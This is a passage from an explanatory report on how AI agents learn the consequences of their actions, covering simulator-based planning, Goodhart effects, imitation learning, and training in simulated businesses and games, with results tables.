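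An analysis of 160 runs by ARC Prize, the benchmark's organizer, found other errors. Agents noticed what an action did in one place but did not work out the general rule. They also borrowed rules from familiar games, or finished an early level without learning anything that helped on later ones. Checking every screen exactly may also lead an agent to spend its effort reproducing irrelevant visual details.

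Replay can expose errors in a program, but a program that passes may still be wrong. For the shop that stocked only 6 bottles of milk when customers wanted 10, a program that set demand at exactly 6 would pass every replay, because the shop sold only 6. Shops are also harder to check than these games because demand varies by chance. No program can predict every day's sales exactly, so the agent has to judge whether a gap between predicted and actual sales is due to chance or a mistake in the program's rules.

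### Code and advice in CivWorldBench

CivWorldBench, the forecasting test built on the strategy game Freeciv, has chance events and competing players. Li and colleagues asked five models to each write a program that simulates the next stretch of a game. The harness ran each program 50 times with different random numbers. A model could rewrite its program up to three times if the program crashed or failed to reproduce earlier parts of the game.

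Writing code helped GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the five models, predict the effects of interventions. Its capture score, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting no effect, rose from −0.53 to −0.24. Filling in a table of intermediate steps without writing code raised it to −0.30. Writing code lowered the other four models' scores by about 0.14 to 0.23. Even with code, Sol did worse than always predicting no effect, and its ordinary forecasts got worse. Sol's result comes from only 30 decision points, compared with 190 for the others.

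Li and colleagues then tested whether advice from a model improves play. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next controlled one civilization for 150 turns in each of 76 worlds, either alone or with forecasts and advice. It averaged 157 points alone, 164 with advice from another copy of itself and 161 with advice from Kimi K3, but both differences could be due to chance.

In a more closely matched experiment, Li and colleagues started from the same saved game each time. The agent either reviewed its own plan or revised it after advice, and the researchers played each final plan four times, for 20 turns each time. The table shows the average gain from advice over self-review in 36 worlds. Forecasting and hidden-state scores are percentages of the best achievable result.

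| Adviser | Gain in points (95% interval) | Forecasting | Hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.40 (−0.26 to 3.00) | 30% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.28 (−0.47 to 3.11) | 34% | 20% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 0.19 (−1.38 to 1.69) | 24% | 12% |
| Kimi K3 | −0.66 (−2.70 to 1.33) | 37% | 3% |

Kimi K3 was the best forecaster but the least helpful adviser. The clearest result is that Opus helped more than Kimi, by 1.94 points (0.55 to 3.54). Sol and Opus were better than Kimi at inferring what the other civilizations were like and at predicting whether an action would raise or lower a quantity. These results fit the idea that good advice depends more on causal knowledge than on forecasting, but four advisers are too few to establish it.

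In one game, the agent had nine cities, 83 gold and a powerful enemy nearby. It planned to give up two undefended cities because it put the chance of losing them at 100%. Opus pointed out that this figure assumed the enemy would attack, and recommended buying a defender for a third city. The agent bought one and moved another into one of the cities it had planned to give up. It finished with 124 points and about four cities on average, compared with 102 points and about two under the original plan. Opus's advice corrected a mistake about cause and effect, even though its own forecast for the original plan had been far too optimistic.

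In another game, Sol estimated a 7% chance of losing any city but still recommended higher taxes and stronger defences. The agent followed this advice and set aside more gold than Sol had suggested. No city fell under either plan, and the agent scored 8 points lower because of the lost research. Li and colleagues picked both examples after seeing the results, so the examples illustrate how advice works, not how often it helps.

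The advisers were better at suggesting plans than at choosing between them. Li and colleagues took all the plans for each world, picked the one that did best in two trial runs and tested it in two others. Including the advised plans raised the result by 2.36 points over choosing only between the original and self-reviewed plans. When they instead picked the plan with the best forecast, no adviser produced a clear gain. A real shop can't try six plans from the same starting point, so it would have to rely on forecasts, the less dependable method.

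### When the simulator becomes the proxy

An agent that picks the plan with the highest predicted profit is maximizing a proxy for actual profit. The more plans it compares, the more likely it is to pick one that looks good only because the simulator is wrong. Suppose every plan is really worth $100 and the simulator's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of $20. The highest prediction will average about $131 among 10 plans and about $150 among 100, but the agent will earn $100 either way.

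Random errors of this kind mostly cause disappointment. A systematic error can cause a large loss. Suppose a shop buys bread for $1 a loaf and has sold 100 loaves a day at $2.00 and 96 at $2.20. It writes a simulator that extends this trend in a straight line, so demand is 140 − 20 × price. In reality, the trend holds only up to $2.50. Above that price, customers go to the supermarket, and the shop loses 10 sales for every extra 10 cents. Ignoring waste, the daily profits are:

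| Price | Predicted profit | Actual profit |
|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $100 | $100 |
| $2.20 | $115 | $115 |
| $2.50 | $135 | $135 |
| $3.00 | $160 | $80 |
| $4.00 | $180 | $0 |

The simulator matches every past sale. An agent that considers prices only up to $2.50 earns $135 a day, but one that searches more thoroughly finds the simulator's maximum at $4.00, charges that price, and sells nothing. This is extremal Goodhart, in which a relationship breaks down outside the range where people observed it.

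Language models can make a similar mistake in a single step. In one of Chen and Chen's examples, an agent standing at a garbage can had to take a CD from it. The agent correctly preferred this action until it simulated walking to the garbage can. The simulation predicted that it would arrive and find the CD, so the useless walk got the higher score. Ni and colleagues found a related bias in Diplomacy, where models overestimated how often their plans would succeed.

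The last step of the loop gives some protection. If the shop first tries $2.60, the program predicts 88 sales and the shop makes about 80, a difference that should reveal the error after a few days. Small price changes also limit the damage in the meantime.

This works badly when the consequences arrive late. A simulator of a produce wholesaler that ignores how customers react to short deliveries would match the records for the first few weeks, and during those weeks a planner would recommend leaving orders short whenever this was cheaper than buying the missing goods. Rodionov suggests that agents keep several competing models and choose actions whose results would distinguish between them. The wholesaler's agent could write one program in which customers react and another in which they don't, then deliver in full to only half of its customers and see whose orders fall.

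## Training agents on the consequences of their actions

Unlike consulting a simulator, training changes the model itself, so it may choose well without one. The simplest method is imitation, in which researchers collect records of good decisions and train the model to predict each decision from the situation that led to it.

### What a record of good decisions leaves out

A record of good decisions may not contain the reasons for them. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on the expert's games, but not given the expert's knowledge, learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize. When the model plays, it opens a box at random and predicts a prize with certainty, but finds one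 only half the time. In Pearl's notation, P(prize | open box 1) = 1, but P(prize | do(open box 1)) = ½.

If a shop's previous manager ordered extra bread whenever a café phoned about a party, an agent that copies these orders without hearing the calls will take its own large order as a sign that the bread will sell.

Ortega and colleagues propose that the model treat its own actions as interventions, so that it learns only from what follows them. Applying this remedy requires knowing how the hidden information influenced the expert. The problem disappears if the record includes the phone calls that gave the expert that information.

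A model can also learn the wrong reason for a decision, even when the right one is in the record. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive from images that include the dashboard. A light comes on whenever the human driver brakes, so the network learns to brake when the light is on. It predicts the driver's decisions well but drives badly. A shop agent could similarly learn to order milk when several milk orders are already open, because a busy manager tends to place several orders in a row.

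de Haan and colleagues also cite a driving experiment by a separate team, Wang and colleagues. A network that saw the car's recent path predicted expert decisions better than one that didn't, but it covered about half the distance and had almost twice as many collisions. Their own remedy is an experiment. They train a policy that can ignore any combination of its inputs, then try out different combinations and keep the one that earns the most reward or best matches an expert's answers.

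Even a model that copies an expert well makes occasional mistakes, which lead to situations the expert never faced. A good manager, for instance, rarely runs out of cash, so the record contains few examples of how to recover.

### Copying the most profitable buyers

Bansal and colleagues tried imitation in SMB Bench, their simulated produce wholesaler. They trained Qwen3.6-35B, an open model, on the 65,235 tool calls from leading models' 44 most profitable runs on four training businesses. Its prediction error on held-out records fell from 0.499 to 0.273, which roughly means that the probability it gave to each correct token rose from 61% to 76%.

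They then restored 24 recorded quarters at day 60 and let the trained model finish them. It broke down in 17 of them and never earned more than the recorded run. In 11 of those 17, it wrote a tool call that the software could not read, in 4 it broke the rules for using tools, and in 2 its output was too long.

Bansal and colleagues suggest that the model copied the leading models' actions without the private reasoning that kept track of them. It also copied their habit of making dozens of calls a day, which makes even a rare error dangerous. If one call in a thousand is faulty, the chance of making 1,200 calls without a fault is 30%, close to the 7 in 24 runs that finished. An untrained Qwen3.8 model makes about 7 calls a day, or 220 in 30 days, so at the same error rate it would finish 80% of the time.

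The breakdowns are therefore weak evidence about whether imitation can teach a model how a business works. The seven runs that finished earned $1,284 more on average than the untrained model, but the standard error was $1,763. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) also reports that imitating every long run does not consistently improve the reliability of agents that work at a computer's command line. Its remedy is to train on the early part of every run first, then add only the later parts to which the model already assigns high probability.

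### Practising from recorded mornings

Bansal and colleagues next used the recorded quarters as places to practise instead of actions to copy. They trained a newer model, Qwen3.8-27B, as follows:

1. They choose a recorded quarter from one of the four training businesses, and a morning between day 60 and day 85.
2. The simulator replays every decision up to that morning, which restores the same stock, cash and customers.
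3. The model runs the business from there to the end of the quarter four times. Each time, it faces the same chance events as the recorded buyer did.
4. A run scores 1 if it finishes with a higher profit than the recorded quarter. It scores 0 if it earns less or breaks down.
5. Training makes the choices in successful runs more likely and those in unsuccessful runs less likely.

The strength of this adjustment depends on how rare success was:

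weight = (score − average score) / average score.

One group started on day 66 of a quarter in which Claude Opus 5.5 had already left customers 345 kg short. It went on to finish that quarter with a loss of $3,953. Three of the four new runs did worse and scored 0. The fourth lost $3,693 and scored 1, so the average score was 0.25. The successful run received a weight of (1 − 0.25) / 0.25 = +3, and the others received (0 − 0.25) / 0.25 = −1 each. With two successes, the weights would have been +1 for each success and −1 for each failure. If all four runs succeed or all four fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. This happened in 8 of the 16 groups.

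Because the runs in each group share a starting point and later chance events, differences in profit come from the model's choices. But a run's weight applies to every choice in it, including the bad ones. The successful run switched on protection for all customers' orders on day 82 and also kept spoilage low, and one group isn't enough to tell how much each choice helped. More groups would help to separate the effects, but training used only 64 runs in total.

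Scoring complete quarters captures some late costs. In another group, the run with the highest operating gain ordered 3,458 kg in the last five days. Writing off $808 of unsold stock then put it below the recorded profit.

Bansal and colleagues also tried rewarding profit in dollars, counting a breakdown as a loss of about $65,000. If one run in a group of four breaks down and the other three each lose $20,000, each of those three is $15,000 better than the average of the other runs in the group. Training then strongly encourages them, even if the recorded buyer did far better. Under this reward, the share of runs that finished fell from 100% to 69% within four updates, compared with 94% under the yes-or-no reward.

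Because of the late start, no run lasts more than 30 days, so the model cannot learn from training what its choices in the first two months lead to.

### A business the model had not seen

Bansal and colleagues set aside a sixth business for a single final test. The trained and untrained versions of Qwen3.8-27B each ran it for 12 quarters with the same instructions.

| | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
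| Average profit | −$5,984 | −$4,495 |
| Quarters that lost over $10,000 | 25% (3 of 12) | 8% (1 of 12) |
| Reversals of customer protection per quarter | 5.8 | 1.0 |
| Quarters with full protection from day 0 | 10 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Recognized that empty shelves hide demand | 84.7% | 85.6% |

The profit gain was $1,489 with a standard error of $1,133, so the true effect could plausibly range from a loss of about $700 to a gain of $3,700. Pairing the quarters by condition and random seed shows that one pair accounts for 60% of the total gain. Without that pair, the average gain is about $650.

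In that quarter, the untrained model misread a customer's normal-sized onion order, placed after a short delivery, as evidence that protection was not worth its cost. It switched protection off in 31 calls over two days. Customers went 441 kg short, and the expected loss of future orders reduced the quarter's result by $4,177. If all 31 calls counted as reversals, the quarter accounted for nearly half of the untrained model's total reversals.

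The instructions told both versions of the model to protect every customer from the first morning and warned that buyers who switched protection on and off did worse. The researchers had worked out this advice from the training businesses. The trained model's steadier behaviour is therefore not evidence that it discovered why protection matters. Training mainly made it follow the advice more consistently, which narrowed the knowing-doing gap without adding much knowledge.

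The wording of the instructions could matter more than the training. On a fifth business, used for development, the researchers changed the instructions to let the model drop protection when it was "clearly uneconomic". Short deliveries rose from at most 16 kg a quarter to 456 kg, and the average result went from a profit to a loss of $4,473. Under the standard instructions, the trained model beat the untrained one by $1,203 on the same business, but only because one untrained run broke down and was counted as a $25,000 loss. Among quarters that finished, the trained model earned $859 less than the untrained one.

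### Protected customers and empty shelves

GPT-6 Astra earned $1,969 a quarter on the sixth business, over $6,000 more than the trained model. Each received produce equal to about 89% of total demand, but the trained model met 74% of walk-in demand, compared with Astra's 80%. The trained model also spent $11,868 a quarter on emergency purchases, while Astra spent $4,190.

Emergency purchases are so expensive that a business can afford to cover shortages with them only if shortages are rare. On average, the trained model held 0.89 days of stock and its suppliers took 1.32 days to deliver, so it often ran short before the next delivery. It made emergency purchases on 72 of the 90 days. Nearly 90% of its emergency spending went on shortages it could have avoided by accepting earlier wholesale offers on credit.

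Another instruction probably caused part of the problem. It told the model not to stock more of a product than it could sell before the shop marked it down. The shop marks down 12 of its 20 products after two days, although they keep for at least a week. The model lost only $488 to spoilage, so it was avoiding a small cost at the expense of a much larger one. Bansal and colleagues did not rerun the quarters with more stock, so they can't say how much this would have helped.

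Emergency purchases also used up cash. In 5 of the 12 quarters, the trained model at some point had too little money to pay for the protection it had promised. The untrained version had the same problem in 6 quarters, so training did not cause it. In its worst quarter, the trained model lost $12,657 and stopped protecting customers on day 83.

The trained model's handling of a failing supplier suggests a habit that suited the fifth business better than the sixth. On the fifth, another supplier could also deliver within a day, and the model cut the failing supplier's share of its orders from 64% to 47%. On the sixth, the reliable alternatives took two days. The model noted that the failing supplier was cancelling 15% to 20% of its cases, yet it raised that supplier's share from 67% to 75%. To use the slower suppliers, it needed to infer that longer delivery times require more stock. Claude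 Fable 5.1 held 1.4 days of stock, bought from two-day suppliers and spent only $10 on emergency purchases.

### Learning to predict what an action does

Another approach trains the model on what its actions do, without any reward. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, start from an expert's record. At each step, the model suggests several other actions, and the researchers carry them out and record the results. They use these results in two ways:

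- **Prediction.** The model learns to predict what follows each action, then learns to imitate the expert.
- **Reflection.** The model compares the results, writes an explanation of why the expert's action was better, and learns to produce both the explanation and the action.

This fills a gap that Ortega and colleagues identified. The model chooses the extra actions without the expert's private knowledge, so that knowledge doesn't confound the actions' observed effects.

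Both methods beat plain imitation in all 24 combinations of three models and eight tests. The table shows success rates for Llama 3.1 8B.

| | Imitation | Prediction | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | 80.5% | 85.9% | 85.2% |
| Household tasks, unfamiliar settings | 63.3% | 78.1% | 72.7% |
| Online shopping (WebShop) | 47.3% | 58.6% | 58.2% |
| Travel planning | 17.2% | 25.0% | 32.2% |
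| Using software tools | 16.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| Using tools, altered conditions | 6.7% | 7.6% | 8.0% |

The model needed to see the real results of actions. When it learned instead from explanations of the expert's actions, written without trying any alternatives, its success on WebShop fell from 47.3% to 25.0%. Its gains in unfamiliar household settings suggest that what it learned applies beyond the rooms it trained in. But these settings follow the same rules as the training ones, so they are a weaker test of generalization than a new business with different suppliers would be. When tools were altered, for example by removing a needed function, success stayed below 10%.

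Training a model to predict the next observation doesn't always help. In *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction*, Cai, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on four kinds of task. Learning to predict the next observation raised its success at science experiments from 70.2% to 79.8% but lowered it on WebShop from 94.5% to 83.0%. Overall, it did slightly worse than plain imitation (59.6% against 61.1%). Their model was smaller than those of Zhang and colleagues, which may partly explain why the two studies' results differ.

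Cai and colleagues argue that the next observation often leaves out what the agent needs to know to decide. In their method, the model first writes down its beliefs about its surroundings and its open questions. A search collects relevant cases from earlier runs, and a larger model uses them to correct the beliefs and answer the questions. Training on these answers raised the overall result to 69.3% and beat plain imitation on all four kinds of task. However, a panel of three language models judged the claims in these answers factually correct in only 80% of a sample.

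Predicting only the next day also teaches a model little about delayed effects, such as a café cutting its orders two weeks after a short delivery. *Role-Agent* (2026) rewards correct predictions several steps ahead. *EnvRL* (2026) adds two side tasks to reinforcement learning: predicting the next state and working out which action led from one state to another. It reports gains in several long-horizon environments. Neither kind of prediction will teach a model about the café unless the training covers the weeks in which the café's orders fall.

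### Which lessons carry over

In *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning*, Men, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch so the researchers knew exactly what each model had seen. The task is to make a target item by combining ingredients according to invented recipes, across three worlds based on alchemy, livestock and electronics. Short tasks take up to 5 steps, medium ones 6 to 8, and long ones at least 9.

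Some models learned to name the next action directly. Others first wrote out the recipe, checked which ingredients they had and worked backwards to the next step. Writing out the recipe raised success by 9 percentage points on short tasks, 39 on medium ones and 46 on long ones. But the models didn't combine single steps into longer plans on their own. A model trained only on short tasks completed 90% of short tasks but under 1% of medium ones.

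A small share of longer examples helped, though less on the longest tasks. Adding 5% of the available medium examples raised the share of medium tasks that a model solved at least once in eight attempts from 1% to 52%. Adding 5% of the long examples raised the same measure for long tasks to only 11%, and reaching 79% took half of them. Average success across the three task lengths fell from 79% when all the example types showed good decisions to 15% when two thirds of them showed bad ones.

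Men and colleagues then tried two ways to repair this weakened model. The first rewarded it only for finishing the task. The second used a teacher model to evaluate every token the student wrote during its own attempts. The table shows average success across all three lengths, starting from 15%.

| Length of training tasks | Reward for finishing | Teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 23% | 34% |
| Medium | 15% | 34% |
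| Long | 14% | 34% |

Rewarding the model for finishing failed on longer tasks because it almost never finished one, so it had few successes to learn from. Bansal and colleagues' groups with four failures had the same problem, and starting late in the quarter reduces it by shortening the task. The teacher in this experiment solved every task, but no perfect teacher is available for running a shop.

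The clearest evidence about transfer comes from changing what the teacher knew. Men and colleagues took a model trained on equal numbers of good and bad example types and gave it further training in the alchemy world only. One teacher used the recipes the student already knew. Another used different recipes for the same goods. These are the success rates on medium tasks:

| | Alchemy | Livestock | Electronics |
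|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 13% | 10% | 5% |
| Teacher with the same recipes | 42% | 31% | 26% |
| Teacher with different recipes | 6% | 27% | 21% |

Both teachers improved the student's results in the two worlds where it had no further training, because it had learned a way of planning that also worked there. But the teacher with different recipes damaged the student's knowledge of alchemy without replacing it. The three worlds have the same structure and no hidden reactions, so transfer should be easier between them than between real businesses. A buyer trained at one wholesaler may likewise keep the habit of checking stock and delivery times before ordering, but it would still have to learn how quickly the new suppliers deliver and how the new customers react to a short delivery.
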